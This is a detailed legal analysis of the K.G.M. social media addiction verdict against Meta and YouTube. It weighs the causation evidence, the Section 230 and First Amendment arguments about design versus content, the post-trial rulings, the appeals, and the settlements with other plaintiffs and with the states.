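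Whether social media addiction exists as a condition is disputed. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the standard American reference for psychiatrists, does not list it. Krishna told the jury that she would not use the term. Judge Kuhl had ruled in September that the omission did not prevent other experts from testifying that the condition exists. Lembke applied the general criteria for addiction. Some researchers use a nine-question scale adapted from the manual's criteria for gaming disorder.

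The dispute over addiction mattered less than the time spent on it suggests, because the verdict form required jurors to decide whether negligence had harmed K.G.M., not whether she was an addict. A juror who rejected the word "addiction" could still find that notifications and an endless feed had made her lose sleep and worsened her depression.

#### Parental controls

Both companies reminded jurors that they offered safety features and ways to limit use. KEYT reported that K.G.M.'s mother had tried to block Instagram, but K.G.M. got around the block when she was about 9.

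Meta could argue from this that a better design would not have protected her, because a determined child will defeat any safeguard. K.G.M. could reply that a control is poor if a 9-year-old can defeat it, but that reply came close to a complaint about weak age checks, which Section 230 barred. The episode helped K.G.M. more as an answer to the suggestion that her mother had done nothing.

#### YouTube's separate defense

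Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Google lawyer on YouTube* that YouTube's lawyer told jurors in his opening statement that the case involved neither social media nor addiction. The company compared itself to television and relied on its records of K.G.M.'s viewing, which had averaged about half an hour a day in recent years. Huamani and Ortutay also reported that she had watched about one minute a day of YouTube Shorts, a feed of brief vertical videos with infinite scroll.

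The half-hour average describes her use in recent years, and she agreed that she uses YouTube less now than she once did, so it is weak evidence of how much she used it at age 7. The Shorts figure is more damaging to her case because it covers the whole period since YouTube launched the feature in 2020. One minute a day is a very weak basis for claiming that infinite scroll on YouTube made her ill. Autoplay is also a doubtful cause if, as Li argued, her use had already declined by the time YouTube introduced it.

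The comparison with television was less convincing, because K.G.M. used YouTube in ways that viewers can't use television. She had uploaded 240 videos by the age of 10 and created extra accounts to make her channel look popular. Her history as a creator fits Judge Kuhl's requirement that the harm come from YouTube's social features, and it suggests that likes, comments and notifications were a stronger basis for the claim than autoplay. However, what hurt her may have been other users' opinions of her videos rather than the features themselves. Ramin Mojtabai, another of the plaintiffs' experts, had cited internal Instagram research in which 10% of surveyed adolescents reported comparing themselves unfavorably with others on YouTube, but that research also doesn't separate the effect of the features from the effect of other users.

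### Experiments on the features themselves

Experiments could help with the problem Bagot's answer exposed. Researchers could randomly assign teenagers to watch with or without autoplay, show both groups the same kinds of videos, and measure their sleep and depression several months later. Random assignment would make it hard to blame a difference between the groups on family conflict or on sad teenagers choosing to watch more.

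Hank Lee, Sauvik Das and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built Purpose Mode, a browser extension that removes infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations from social media sites. Scientific American reported that participants in a small study spent an average of about 21 fewer minutes a day on the sites and felt less distracted. Some also liked the platforms more.

The result supports the claim that design affects how long people stay, but it does not isolate the effect of any one feature. The extension removed recommendations, infinite scroll and autoplay together, and recommendations were the only one of the three for which K.G.M.'s jurors could not hold the companies liable. If removing recommendations accounted for most of the 21 minutes, the study would offer little evidence about the features that remained in her case. The researchers also measured time and distraction,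 not depression or body dysmorphia. And an average is a poor guide to how somebody like K.G.M. would respond. She might have gained far more than 21 minutes from a feed that stopped, or might have found a way around the change.

Other experiments measure harm more directly. Jean Twenge, a psychologist and one of the plaintiffs' experts, relied on studies that randomly assigned people to give up or reduce social media for at least two weeks. She reported that they became less lonely and less depressed. Those studies are better evidence of cause and effect than surveys, but people who leave Instagram escape its posts as well as its notifications, so the improvement could come from either.

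The research on filters comes closer to isolating a single feature. Drew Cingel, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, cited an experiment in which seeing other people's manipulated photographs worsened viewers' body image immediately afterward. The companies replied that those photographs were third-party content. Cingel also cited research on people who edited pictures of themselves, which is much closer to what K.G.M. did. In that research, editing was associated with poorer body image in some adolescents and young adults, but the association doesn't show whether editing worsened their body image or whether people with poorer body image edited more.

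The plaintiffs' experts relied partly on brain imaging in their evidence about likes and notifications. Telzer and her colleagues reported in 2023 that adolescents who habitually checked social media later showed stronger brain responses when they expected social feedback, while those who checked less showed the opposite pattern. The study followed the same adolescents over time, which makes it more informative than a single survey. But the researchers did not assign anyone to check more often, and a stronger brain response is not an illness. Telzer told *The New York Times* that "we can't make causal claims that social media is changing the brain".

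K.G.M. argued that the features kept her online longer and that the extra use made her ill. The Purpose Mode study offers some support for the first claim, and experiments in which people cut back on social media offer some for the second. Neither kind of experiment tested both claims in the same people, so the jurors had to connect them using what K.G.M. and the people who had treated her said about her life.

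## Whether a platform's design can be separated from its content

K.G.M.'s case depended on the idea that a feed can harm a child regardless of which posts it contains. Several well-known critics of the verdict reject this idea, including some who have no sympathy for Meta. Bloomberg Government called the opponents of such lawsuits "an unlikely coalition".

### The case against the distinction

In the Techdirt article *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta*, the technology site's editor, Mike Masnick, imagines an Instagram where every post is a video of paint drying. The app still has infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but nobody becomes addicted or sues. Masnick concludes that these features are harmless in themselves and matter only because of the posts they deliver. On his view, Section 230 forbids lawsuits over the feed because they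 are really lawsuits over other people's posts.

Goldman, in *Comments on the Jury Verdict*, argues that social media consists of third-party content, so configuring the service is an editorial decision about how to present that content. Criticizing the Massachusetts ruling, he compared Meta to a printed newspaper, whose editor decides whether to run a story, whether to put it on the front page and how large to make the headline. He sees these as parts of a single decision to publish, and he thinks the same of Instagram's choice of when to deliver a new post. He warns that if courts treat presentation separately, plaintiffs will always say they are suing over presentation, and Section 230 will no longer have any effect.

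Another objection is that everyone who makes media tries to hold attention, as novelists do with cliffhangers. In *Why tech giants shouldn't be liable for creating addictive platforms*, an opinion article from the week the trial opened, Chemerinsky applies this argument to algorithms. He considers them a form of speech and sees no reason to treat them differently from novels or television scripts.

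### The replies

Masnick's experiment shows that there would be no harm without content, but not that the content is the legal wrong. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court made this point when Meta argued that its features could not addict anyone without posts. The court wrote that the features' need for "some content to function is not controlling". It also quoted a Ninth Circuit remark about a website that hosts posts, which said that publishing is a necessary cause of "just about everything" the site is involved in. If that connection were enough for Section 230 to apply, a company that hosts posts could hardly ever be liable for anything.

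Suppose a cinema locks its fire exits during a popular film and people are hurt in a fire. Nobody would have been hurt if the film hadn't drawn a crowd, but the victims can sue over the locked exits without complaining about the film.

Masnick's experiment also removes everything interesting from the feed. A fairer test of K.G.M.'s theory would be to replace one interesting subject with another and see whether the child stays up just as late. The Massachusetts justices accepted an allegation of this kind when they called the state's claim "indifferent as to the content published". K.G.M. had to prove hers, and her evidence was much stronger on how long she used the apps than on which feature kept her using them.

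Casey Newton, a technology journalist, reverses the experiment in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*. He imagines an app with the same posts, including ones about eating disorders and self-harm, but without autoplay or push notifications. Users must tap a button to see each post. Newton thinks fewer people would obviously be harmed.

Newton is probably right, but his choice of posts makes his experiment a weaker defense of the verdict than it seems. A girl who taps less sees fewer posts about eating disorders, so she may be better off mainly because she has missed their message. Newton says that added friction changes the "dosage". His experiment would support K.G.M.'s theory better if the posts were harmless and the injury were lost sleep.

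Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, answered Goldman in Scientific American. He said courts already distinguish what a book contains from how it is printed, although the boundary is unsettled, and platforms are closer to the printer. He compared them to a slot machine that keeps track of a player's favorite games, buzzes in the player's pocket when friends start playing, and spins the next round automatically. Dickinson thinks Section 230 exists mainly to spare companies the burden of moderating what users post. A claim that a company should never have built a certain feature doesn't impose that burden.

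The slot machine's buzzing and automatic spin correspond to notifications and autoplay, which K.G.M.'s jurors could consider. Its ability to identify the player's favorite games corresponds to recommendations, and the jurors could not hold the companies liable for those. The comparison therefore makes her case look stronger than the one she was allowed to present.

Goldman's newspaper comparison still has force. Even the Massachusetts justices agreed that infinite scroll and the other features are "publishing tools", unlike Snapchat's speed filter. Goldman suggested that this concession might help Meta's First Amendment defense. But his examples of front pages and headlines concern how an editor treats a particular story, while infinite scroll treats every post alike. A notification at 2 a.m. is like a newspaper delivery driver ringing the doorbell at that hour, which a family can object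 to regardless of what the newspaper printed.

The reply to Chemerinsky is that a cliffhanger is part of the story, so an author cannot remove it without rewriting the book. Newton points out that YouTube, by contrast, can turn off autoplay without changing any video. This reply is weaker when the comparison is to television, because a network can also start the next program without a pause. K.G.M. would have to accept that a streaming service might be negligent toward children too, or argue that Instagram and YouTube go much further. Judge Kuhl's emphasis on the alleged manipulation of minors supports the second argument, but it is hard to say when persistent efforts to hold a child's attention become manipulation.

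Chemerinsky also relies on the Supreme Court's finding in *Brown* that California had shown at best a correlation between violent video games and very small effects on children. He takes this to mean that the government "could not possibly" prove causation, which overstates a ruling about the evidence California had. K.G.M. also had to prove only her own injury, not justify a law covering every child in the state. But if an appeals court decides that the features are speech, it may require stronger proof of harm than the substantial factor test does.

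### Cause, duty and remedy

The verdict's critics and defenders often answer different questions. Masnick focuses mainly on what caused the harm. Goldman focuses on what kind of decision the company made, which affects whether the law can impose a duty regarding it. Newton cares most about what the company would have to change. A claim can look like a design claim under one of these questions and a content claim under another.

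| Feature | What caused the harm? | What duty did the company breach? | What would it have to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | A feed without an end, filled with posts that interested the child | A duty not to make it needlessly hard for a child to stop | Add stopping points and leave every post available |
| Like counts | The number, the way the app delivers it, or both | A duty not to use social approval to make a child check compulsively | Deliver likes differently, or hide the number |
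| Personalized recommendations | Largely the posts that the algorithm selected | A duty to take care in selecting posts for a child | Select different posts, or stop using her past behavior to select them |

#### Infinite scroll

The distinction between design and content is clearest when considering remedies. Newton's tap button would not remove any content from Instagram. When Meta argued that Section 230 might rule out any eventual remedy, the Massachusetts justices similarly said Meta had not shown that a remedy would require changes to what users post.

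A tap button would probably reduce how much a child sees in one night, as intended, but she could still see the remaining posts in the morning.

The duty is also fairly easy to state without mentioning content. A juror could decide whether Instagram should have given a 10-year-old a stopping point without knowing whether she was watching dance videos or football. Goldman can reply that the feed's length is a publishing decision, like an editor's choice of how many pages to print. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't turn the complaint into one about what the posts said.

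The cause is less certain. As with autoplay, lost sleep is easier to blame on the feature than an injury to body image is.

#### Like counts

Masnick's thought experiment works poorly for like counts, because the posts beside them may not matter. A girl could be hurt because her video of drying paint got fewer likes than her friend's. The harm comes from a message, but that message is a number the app displays, not another user's video.

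Users provide the likes on Instagram, but the company adds them up and displays the total. Proving that this total is Instagram's own content, rather than its users', could help K.G.M. under Section 230 but hurt her under the First Amendment.

Notifications about likes also come partly from the platform and partly from its users. The Massachusetts justices remarked that Meta appears to be the provider of the information in its notifications. Goldman responded by asking what the notifications contain and where that content comes from. If Instagram notifies a girl that a friend liked her photograph, Meta wrote the message using information her friend supplied.

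The protection may also vary with the kind of feedback. The *Harvard Law Review* comment on the Ninth Circuit's decision suggests that a machine-generated view count might deserve less protection than a user's comment. A like count falls between the two, because a machine adds up choices people made.

The remedy depends on whether K.G.M. objects to when Instagram delivers likes or to the like count itself. Instagram could deliver likes as they arrive, and users would still get the same information. Hiding the count would remove information from the screen, so it is harder to call that a change to design alone.

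#### Personalized recommendations

The distinction between design and content is weakest for recommendations. A recommendation algorithm mainly affects a child by selecting which posts she sees. Even a claim about lost sleep, which need not concern the subject of any one video, depends on how well the algorithm selects videos she wants to watch.

The best recent argument for separating design from content is in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026). Meta, Google and TikTok had asked a federal court to stop California from restricting personalized feeds for minors under its addictive feeds law, and Judge Davila refused on 5 August. The companies said that moderation and personalization were too intertwined to separate, so he examined how their systems work.

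Each company first removes posts that break its rules, such as hate speech. Its models then predict how a particular user will respond to the remaining posts. Meta's models, for example, estimate the chance that the user will like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end. The system combines these estimates into a single score that it uses to rank the posts. Davila accepted that removing hate speech expresses a judgment about it. But he noted that when the companies show someone cat videos, it is not because their executives think cats are good. He called personalization "merely a mirror" of what users already seem to want.

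In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) thinks the distinction between design and content is tenuous. He notes that, according to the *Moody* majority, the companies' judgments about what is unworthy of promotion show up in their main feeds. The feed a user sees therefore combines moderation with prediction. He also asks why a choice should need moral weight before the Constitution protects it. The companies are appealing to the Ninth Circuit.

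Davila convincingly rebuts the claim that engineers cannot separate the two steps, but he is less convincing on whether personalization has anything to do with content. Even if a model shows a girl a dieting video only because it predicts she will finish it, the model still determines that she sees that video rather than one about cats.

Davila's reasoning could also hurt plaintiffs under Section 230. If a feed only reflects users' interests and contains no message from the company, it is harder to treat its recommendations as the company's own speech, as the Third Circuit did in *Anderson*. To defeat both the First Amendment and Section 230 defenses, a plaintiff would have to argue that personalization is neither the company's speech nor the publication of anyone else's. Davila did not decide that question, because his case concerned the First Amendment.

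A platform can change its recommendation system without removing any posts. Under the California law, a child can still ask for a particular creator's videos, but her default feed might contain almost nothing that she would have seen before the law. Newton accepts that design and content overlap here, and writes that both would change if Instagram's algorithm promoted only educational posts. He thinks courts should apply strict scrutiny to any limit on the kinds of lawful content that platforms may recommend. He supports the verdict but defends the distinction between design and content mainly for features such as autoplay and late-night notifications.

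Pixel Envy's *A Different Perspective on the ‘Design Choices’ Social Media Company Verdicts* defends liability more broadly. Large platforms fill their feeds with posts users did not request, and someone who dislikes Instagram's main feed can only stop using the app. This is a good reason to hold companies responsible for what they recommend, but it is also an argument for narrowing Section 230, because it concerns the posts they select.

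### What might happen to other services

Masnick fears that the theory will spread from Meta to everyone else. His examples include a gaming group whose software highlights active conversations, a forum for people with chronic illnesses that sends an email when someone replies, and a local news site that shows the newest comments first. These design choices may all encourage people to return. EdSurge's *Why the Social Media Addiction Case Isn’t Over Yet* (2026) quotes a similar prediction that "all tech companies" with such features will have to reconsider them, especially if they have many young users.

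Most of Masnick's examples would make weak negligence cases. A plaintiff suing the patients' forum would have to prove that reply emails created a foreseeable danger, that a reasonable operator would not have sent them, and that they made her ill. The forum could also point out that Judge Kuhl based the duty on companies' alleged manipulation of minors.

Masnick's better argument is about the cost of proving this. Section 230 lets a court dismiss a weak case before discovery, while the legal bills are still fairly small. If a plaintiff can avoid dismissal by alleging an addictive feature, a small forum could go bankrupt before it won, because a judge has to assume at first that the allegation is true. Lawyers who are paid from damages have little reason to sue a forum with no money, but that doesn't do much to protect a medium-sized company with insurance. Masnick also says that TikTok and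 Snap settled because of the cost of a trial. Pixel Envy doubts this and suggests that the companies may have expected to lose. Neither has evidence of the companies' reasons.

Encryption is the most worrying example because supporters and critics of the verdicts largely agree about it. In the New Mexico case, the state argued that Meta had endangered children by encrypting Messenger because this hid predators' messages from the police. Masnick warns that companies may stop adding protections that benefit almost everyone. Newton is alarmed too, although he thinks encryption was at best a side issue in that case. The harm there came from what predators wrote to children, so a court that took K.G.M.'s theory seriously would not treat encryption like infinite scroll, even though both can be called "design".

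Masnick also predicts that companies will stop studying the risks of their own features, because lawyers will use the research against them. The negligence standard weakens that incentive somewhat, since a company is also liable for dangers it should have known about. But punitive damages based on conscious disregard require actual knowledge, so companies would still have a reason to avoid the research.

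Plaintiffs have already used a similar theory against an AI chatbot company in *Garcia*. American University's *What Does the Meta and YouTube Ruling Mean for the Future of Tech* (2026) includes a prediction that the theory could "land even harder" against chatbot companies, because they cannot defend themselves by pointing to third-party content. But a chatbot's design would be no easier to separate from its content, because the harmful feature may be the words it produces.

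#### Users who benefit

Goldman worries about people who were not represented at the trial. He writes that any redesign affects all users and may harm communities that depend on social media. Masnick's examples include gay and transgender teenagers in hostile towns, patients with rare diseases, and disabled people whose social lives are mostly online. Goldman adds that social media may have helped K.G.M. cope with her trauma.

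How much these users would lose depends on which feature changes. A gay teenager can still read every message from his friends if Instagram pauses his feed or sends no notifications after midnight. He might lose far more if Instagram stopped recommending accounts and posts, because recommendations may be how he found those friends. The concern about other users is therefore most serious for recommendations, which are also the hardest feature to separate from content. Judge Kuhl's instruction kept liability for recommending posts out of K.G.M.'s case.

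Newton overstates his case when he says that features such as autoplay have almost no value except to the companies, because some people like hands-free viewing. But a company could keep autoplay for adults and turn it off by default for children, if it knew which users were children.

The verdict did not require Meta or YouTube to change anything. They could pay damages and keep their feeds as they are, although thousands of similar claims would make that expensive. American University notes that New Mexico asked a judge to order Meta to change its apps. A judge could at least consider the effect on other users before issuing such an order.

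### The comparison with tobacco

Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., called the litigation the technology industry's "Big Tobacco" moment in a statement from the firm. He was referring to evidence of what executives knew about the harm to families while the executives pursued revenue.

Harvard Law School professor I. Glenn Cohen makes a more careful comparison with tobacco in Harvard Gazette's *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear*, based on the structure of the litigation rather than the products. As with tobacco, different kinds of plaintiffs, here children and attorneys general, are using different legal theories at the same time. He thinks the growing risk makes one large settlement more attractive to the companies.

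Chemerinsky rejects the comparison to tobacco because social media is speech. David French, a columnist quoted by AEI, likewise writes that a social media site delivers speech, not a drug. The *Washington Post*'s editorial board adds that platforms, unlike cigarettes, have great social value when people use them properly. K.G.M. can answer, as no tobacco plaintiff ever had to, that she is suing over how the companies deliver speech. That answer is reasonable for autoplay but weak for recommendations.

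Masnick's medical objection is that cigarettes cause cancer whatever else is happening in a smoker's life, while the effects of social media vary greatly between people. He overstates the contrast, because most smokers never get lung cancer and some are more vulnerable than others. But he is right that the evidence against cigarettes is far stronger. Researchers can measure how much people smoke and compare their rates of cancer. Hours on Instagram are harder to compare, because one person may spend an hour talking to friends and another may spend it reading about self-harm.

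Social media may hold people's attention in ways that cigarettes do not. Judson Brewer, an addiction researcher at Brown University cited in a TribLive commentary, contrasts the unpredictable rewards of social media with cigarettes, which satisfy a craving predictably. According to the commentary, companies also constantly redesign their platforms to hold attention better.

The comparison also fits K.G.M.'s theory poorly. A better-designed cigarette with the same smoke would still be dangerous, because the smoke causes cancer. K.G.M. argued that Instagram and YouTube could have been safer for her with the same posts and videos. If the posts caused the harm in the way smoke does, Masnick would be right and her claim should have failed.

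## The post-trial ruling, the appeal and the cases that settled

Meta and YouTube each asked Judge Kuhl to set the verdict aside or, failing that, to order a new trial. Meta filed its papers on 4 May 2026, and they became public two days later, as Jones (2026) reported for Reuters.

The companies' first request was for judgment notwithstanding the verdict, which would have given them an outright win. A California judge can grant it only if no substantial evidence supports the jury's findings. The judge must accept the evidence that favors the plaintiff and can't decide that a witness was unreliable, so Judge Kuhl had to leave aside the inconsistencies in K.G.M.'s testimony when ruling on this motion.

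She had more freedom on the request for a new trial, because a judge deciding one may weigh the evidence and the witnesses' credibility herself. But she can order a new trial for weak evidence only if she is convinced that the jury clearly should have reached a different verdict. She can also order one for excessive damages or a legal error at trial, such as an incorrect jury instruction.

Both companies relied mainly on Section 230 and the First Amendment. *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* (Varona, 2026) reported that Meta argued at the 4 June hearing that K.G.M. was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms. *Meta, YouTube Move to Toss $6M Social Media Addiction Verdict* (Legaltech News, 2026) reported a second argument, that jurors had heard evidence about content that the law should have excluded. The first argument, if correct, would end the case,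 while the second would more naturally lead to a new trial without that evidence.

### The ruling of 9 June

Judge Kuhl denied all the motions in a 26-page ruling. She noted that she had repeatedly rejected similar arguments from the companies about Section 230 and the First Amendment.

On Section 230, the judge found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused K.G.M.'s harms, including addiction, "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", MediaPost reported. According to Insurance Journal, she also said that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and that jurors had repeatedly been told not to consider content. Her statement about design choices, at least as reported in that short form, is broader than her earlier rulings, which held that Section 230 protects some design choices, such as disappearing messages. The jury instructions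 are a better answer, because courts ordinarily presume that jurors follow them. The companies can reply that this instruction was unusually hard to follow, since one of the plaintiffs' own experts had called content and features "intertwined".

YouTube made the sharpest First Amendment argument. Its lawyers said K.G.M. had "directly targeted speech" by attacking "likes, notifications, and curated feeds", in court papers quoted in City News Service's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026). Judge Kuhl replied that K.G.M.'s harms "flowed directly from that design architecture" and that YouTube's features maximized engagement "to the point of creating addiction", regardless of what they communicated. The judge's answer is convincing for autoplay but less so for likes, because a like count is itself a message.

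The companies' best factual argument concerned causation. *Meta asks judge to overturn verdict in landmark social media addiction trial* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the companies pointed out that one of K.G.M.'s experts had said it would be "impossible" for anyone to determine whether she would have had the same problems if she had never joined Instagram. A civil plaintiff has to prove only what is more likely than not, so this concession is not necessarily fatal under the substantial factor test. An honest expert who is asked for certainty will admit that nobody can know how a childhood would have gone without Instagram. The concession would do far more damage if the expert had meant that nobody could say even which outcome was more likely.

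Judge Kuhl held that the evidence was enough "to support a finding that Instagram design features were a substantial factor", as quoted by the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M. This holding did not require her to agree with the finding.

The judge was blunter about warnings, writing that Meta "never provided adequate warnings" about the harms that its design features posed to minors. Meta's position was weak on this point because nobody disputed the lack of a warning. It was less clear whether a warning would have changed anything, but jurors could rely on the mother's testimony to find that it would have.

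On punitive damages, YouTube argued that there was no evidence it "actually believed its service was harming youth" and continued anyway. Judge Kuhl found substantial evidence that YouTube "prioritized its own profits over the safety concerns of its minor users". For Meta, she found evidence of "willful and conscious disregard", the statute's phrase. Her wording about YouTube is weaker, at least in the passage K.G.M.'s lawyers publicized, because a company can put profit ahead of safety without knowing that anyone is likely to get hurt. YouTube's $900,000 in punitive damages is therefore probably the least secure part of the award.

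### The appeals

Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube followed on 13 July. Parties file a notice only to tell the court that they are appealing. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) said that Meta's lawyers would set out their arguments in later filings, and ABC News said the same of YouTube's. By early December, news outlets do not appear to have reported an opening brief, a brief from an outside group or a hearing. Civil appeals in California often take well over a year, so the lack of reported activity is not a sign of trouble for either side.

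The case goes to the California Court of Appeal, where three justices will read the trial record and hear argument from the lawyers. K.G.M. and Zuckerberg won't testify again. How much the justices defer to the trial court depends on the question they are reviewing.

Appellate courts decide questions of law without deferring to the trial judge, here Judge Kuhl. These questions include what Section 230 means, whether the companies owed K.G.M. a duty of care, and whether the jury instructions stated the law correctly. Calvert, writing for AEI, expects a key issue to be whether Judge Kuhl should have dismissed the case under Section 230 before it reached a jury.

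The justices will also be less bound by precedent than the trial judge was. She had to follow *Wozniak*, the Court of Appeal decision protecting recommendations, but another panel of that court can disagree with it, and with *Lemmon*, the Ninth Circuit's decision on Snapchat's speed filter.

The justices will mostly defer to the jury on questions of fact. They will ask whether substantial evidence supported the findings on negligence and causation, reading the record in K.G.M.'s favor. The companies therefore have little to gain by arguing again that her family, not Instagram, made her ill. When the justices review the findings of malice, they must consider that the jury needed clear and convincing evidence.

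Free speech cases are a partial exception. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), appeals courts examine for themselves the facts that determine whether speech is protected. If the justices decide that a notification is expression, they might independently review whether its timing or its message harmed K.G.M., a question Judge Kuhl left to the jury.

The justices will defer to Judge Kuhl's decisions about evidence unless she acted unreasonably. Even if she made a clear mistake, California courts reverse a civil verdict only if it is reasonably probable that the mistake affected the result. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the state's Supreme Court listed factors for judging mistakes in jury instructions, including how strongly the evidence conflicted and how close the vote was. Both factors help the companies. The jurors deliberated for nine days,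 and their votes on liability were 10–2, so K.G.M. would have had no verdict if two jurors in the majority had changed their minds.

### How the appeal could end

| Outcome | K.G.M.'s award | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 bars her claims | She gets nothing | Most similar claims in the state proceeding would probably fail |
| The jury heard the wrong instructions or evidence | Another jury decides | Judge Kuhl would have to change how she runs later trials |
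| The award is too high or the malice finding fails | She keeps part of the $6 million | Little effect on whether other plaintiffs can sue |
| The court affirms | She keeps $6 million | Similar claims can go to trial, but each plaintiff must prove her own injury |

Jurors found for K.G.M. on both her design claim and her warning claim, so she would lose completely only if the court rejected both. The warning claim could survive if Section 230 protected infinite scroll but did not excuse Meta from warning about it, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers has allowed plaintiffs to argue in Oakland. The justices would then have to decide whether that claim alone supported the full award, because the jurors gave only one figure for damages.

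A new trial seems a greater risk for K.G.M. than news coverage of the appeal suggests. The justices might hold that jurors could consider autoplay but not like counts, and the verdict form does not show which features the jurors blamed. K.G.M. would argue that the evidence about autoplay and the other permitted features was enough by itself to support the verdict. The companies would argue that it was reasonably probable that like counts had changed the outcome.

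A large cut in the award is less likely. Appeals courts rarely reduce compensatory damages for suffering unless the figure is so high that it suggests passion or prejudice. Punitive damages become constitutionally suspect mainly when they are many times the compensatory damages, and here the two are equal. But a company would owe no punitive damages if the appeals court overturned the finding of malice against it.

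The verdict sets no precedent, as Scientific American noted. A published opinion from the Court of Appeal would bind every trial judge in California, including Judge Kuhl, unless another panel disagreed with it. Judge Gonzalez Rogers would normally follow it on California negligence law, but she would not have to accept its reading of Section 230, which is federal law. The California Supreme Court could review the case next. Only the US Supreme Court could settle the meaning of Section 230 for the whole country, and Meta's case from Massachusetts may reach that court first.

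If the court affirmed, later plaintiffs might ask judges to stop Meta from contesting its negligence again. Judges can refuse such requests when granting them would be unfair, and a finding that does not identify a specific feature would be hard to apply to a plaintiff who used Instagram differently.

The appeal is unlikely to resolve whether Instagram and YouTube are products. The jury in K.G.M.'s case did not decide a product liability claim, so the companies have no finding on that question to challenge.

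In a passage quoted by Platformer, Goldman wrote that social media companies face "existential legal liability" and will have to reconfigure their main services unless they get broad relief on appeal. His prediction depends on thousands of other plaintiffs being able to win, and so far only one plaintiff has had to prove her case to a jury in Los Angeles.

### Why no second Los Angeles jury has decided

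The next plaintiff, a boy from Florida known as R.K.C., had settled confidentially with Google, TikTok and Snap. On 22 July, days before jury selection, he dropped his claims against Meta, which said it had paid him nothing, according to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026).

His evidence against Meta was poor. Meta's lawyers said he had opened his Instagram and Facebook accounts about six months before he sued. He then averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 minutes on Facebook. Jessica Nall, a technology litigator at Withers, told Daily Journal that brief use does not rule out harm, but that it is hard to blame an endless feed for injuring somebody who looks at it for a few minutes. The more natural explanation is that he saw something harmful, which would raise the Section 230 defense again.

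Goldman said it was "shocking" that R.K.C. got no money, because Meta must have been willing to pay for a trial rather than a small settlement. He didn't think the dismissal predicted much about other cases. R.K.C.'s use of Meta's apps was nothing like K.G.M.'s use of Instagram, which once reached 16 hours in a day. But K.G.M. also won her claim against YouTube, which is a closer comparison because YouTube's records put her recent viewing at about half an hour a day.

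By late October, the two teenagers whose cases were due to follow K.G.M.'s had each settled or dropped their claims, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Judge Kuhl had scheduled their trial for 28 October. K.D.B., 18, was from Mississippi, and S.J., a 16-year-old girl, was from Illinois. They said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at around 9, and they blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits. Their injuries included depression and eating disorders.

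TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both S.J. and K.D.B. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, two days after jury selection began. Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on 2 November, as Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported. The trial ended without a verdict.

In July, Nall interpreted Meta's refusal to pay R.K.C. as part of a wider effort to get appeals courts to rule on Section 230 and the First Amendment. The October settlements suggest that Meta was more selective about which cases to fight. It refused to pay a plaintiff who had barely used its apps but settled with two who had stronger cases. Its appeal in K.G.M.'s case was already under way, so it did not need to lose a second case to get those rulings.

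Plaintiffs' lawyers also have reason to choose test cases carefully. A defeat would lower the value of every remaining claim, which is probably why R.K.C.'s lawyers gave up rather than face a jury with Meta as the only defendant. Goldman complained that both sides were curating the test cases and that settlements "partially defeat the point" of having them. A private settlement gives other plaintiffs no finding to rely on, and when its terms are secret, they don't learn the amount either. Judge Kuhl expects to hold another group of trials in 2027.

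The first school district case in the federal proceeding also settled. Breathitt County settled first with Google, Snap and ByteDance, according to Legal Examiner, and later with Meta. Hollingsworth LLP's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies* (2026), from a law firm that defends companies, says the first federal trial was due to start on 15 June but the case was resolved days earlier. No jury therefore tested Judge Gonzalez Rogers's narrower list of permitted features. The firm counted more than 800 school district claims and 10,000 individual injury cases still unresolved, far more than earlier counts.

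### Meta's settlement with the states

The state attorneys general did reach trial in Oakland. They sought penalties and changes to Meta's conduct under consumer protection law, rather than damages for one child's illness. At a hearing before the trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers called the states' proposed penalty of $1.4 trillion "unreasonable" and Meta's figure of $4 million "not even a slap on the hand", according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*.

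The parties settled on 26 August, before Zuckerberg could testify. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) put the amount at $17 billion that day. Later reports give a higher figure. Claims Journal, carrying Reuters, describes settlements worth "up to $18 billion" with nearly every state and territory, and Schuettler's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) gives $18 billion and names New Mexico and Florida as the exceptions. "Up to" suggests that the final sum depends on conditions, so $18 billion is best read as a maximum. Either figure is a little over 1% of what the states had asked for and more than 4,000 times what Meta had proposed.

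Meta also agreed to add stronger child-safety measures and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Those changes could affect far more children than K.G.M.'s award. Because Meta accepted them by contract, no court had to decide whether Section 230 or the First Amendment would have allowed a judge to impose them. The agreement does not resolve lawsuits by injured users.

### New Mexico's two cases against Meta

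New Mexico had sued separately and stayed out of the settlement. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought the child-safety case in 2023 after investigators set up a profile for an imaginary 13-year-old girl. He said sexual material and approaches from predators soon flooded the account.

Unlike K.G.M., who claimed negligence, New Mexico relied on its Unfair Practices Act, arguing that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms and had treated children unconscionably. Section 230 is much less of an obstacle to a claim that Meta lied about safety, because that claim concerns Meta's own words. The state can also collect a penalty for each violation without proving that any particular child was injured. The disadvantage is that such a verdict resolves little about design, since Meta could, in principle, have kept infinite scroll and avoided the deception part of the claim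 by being frank about the feature.

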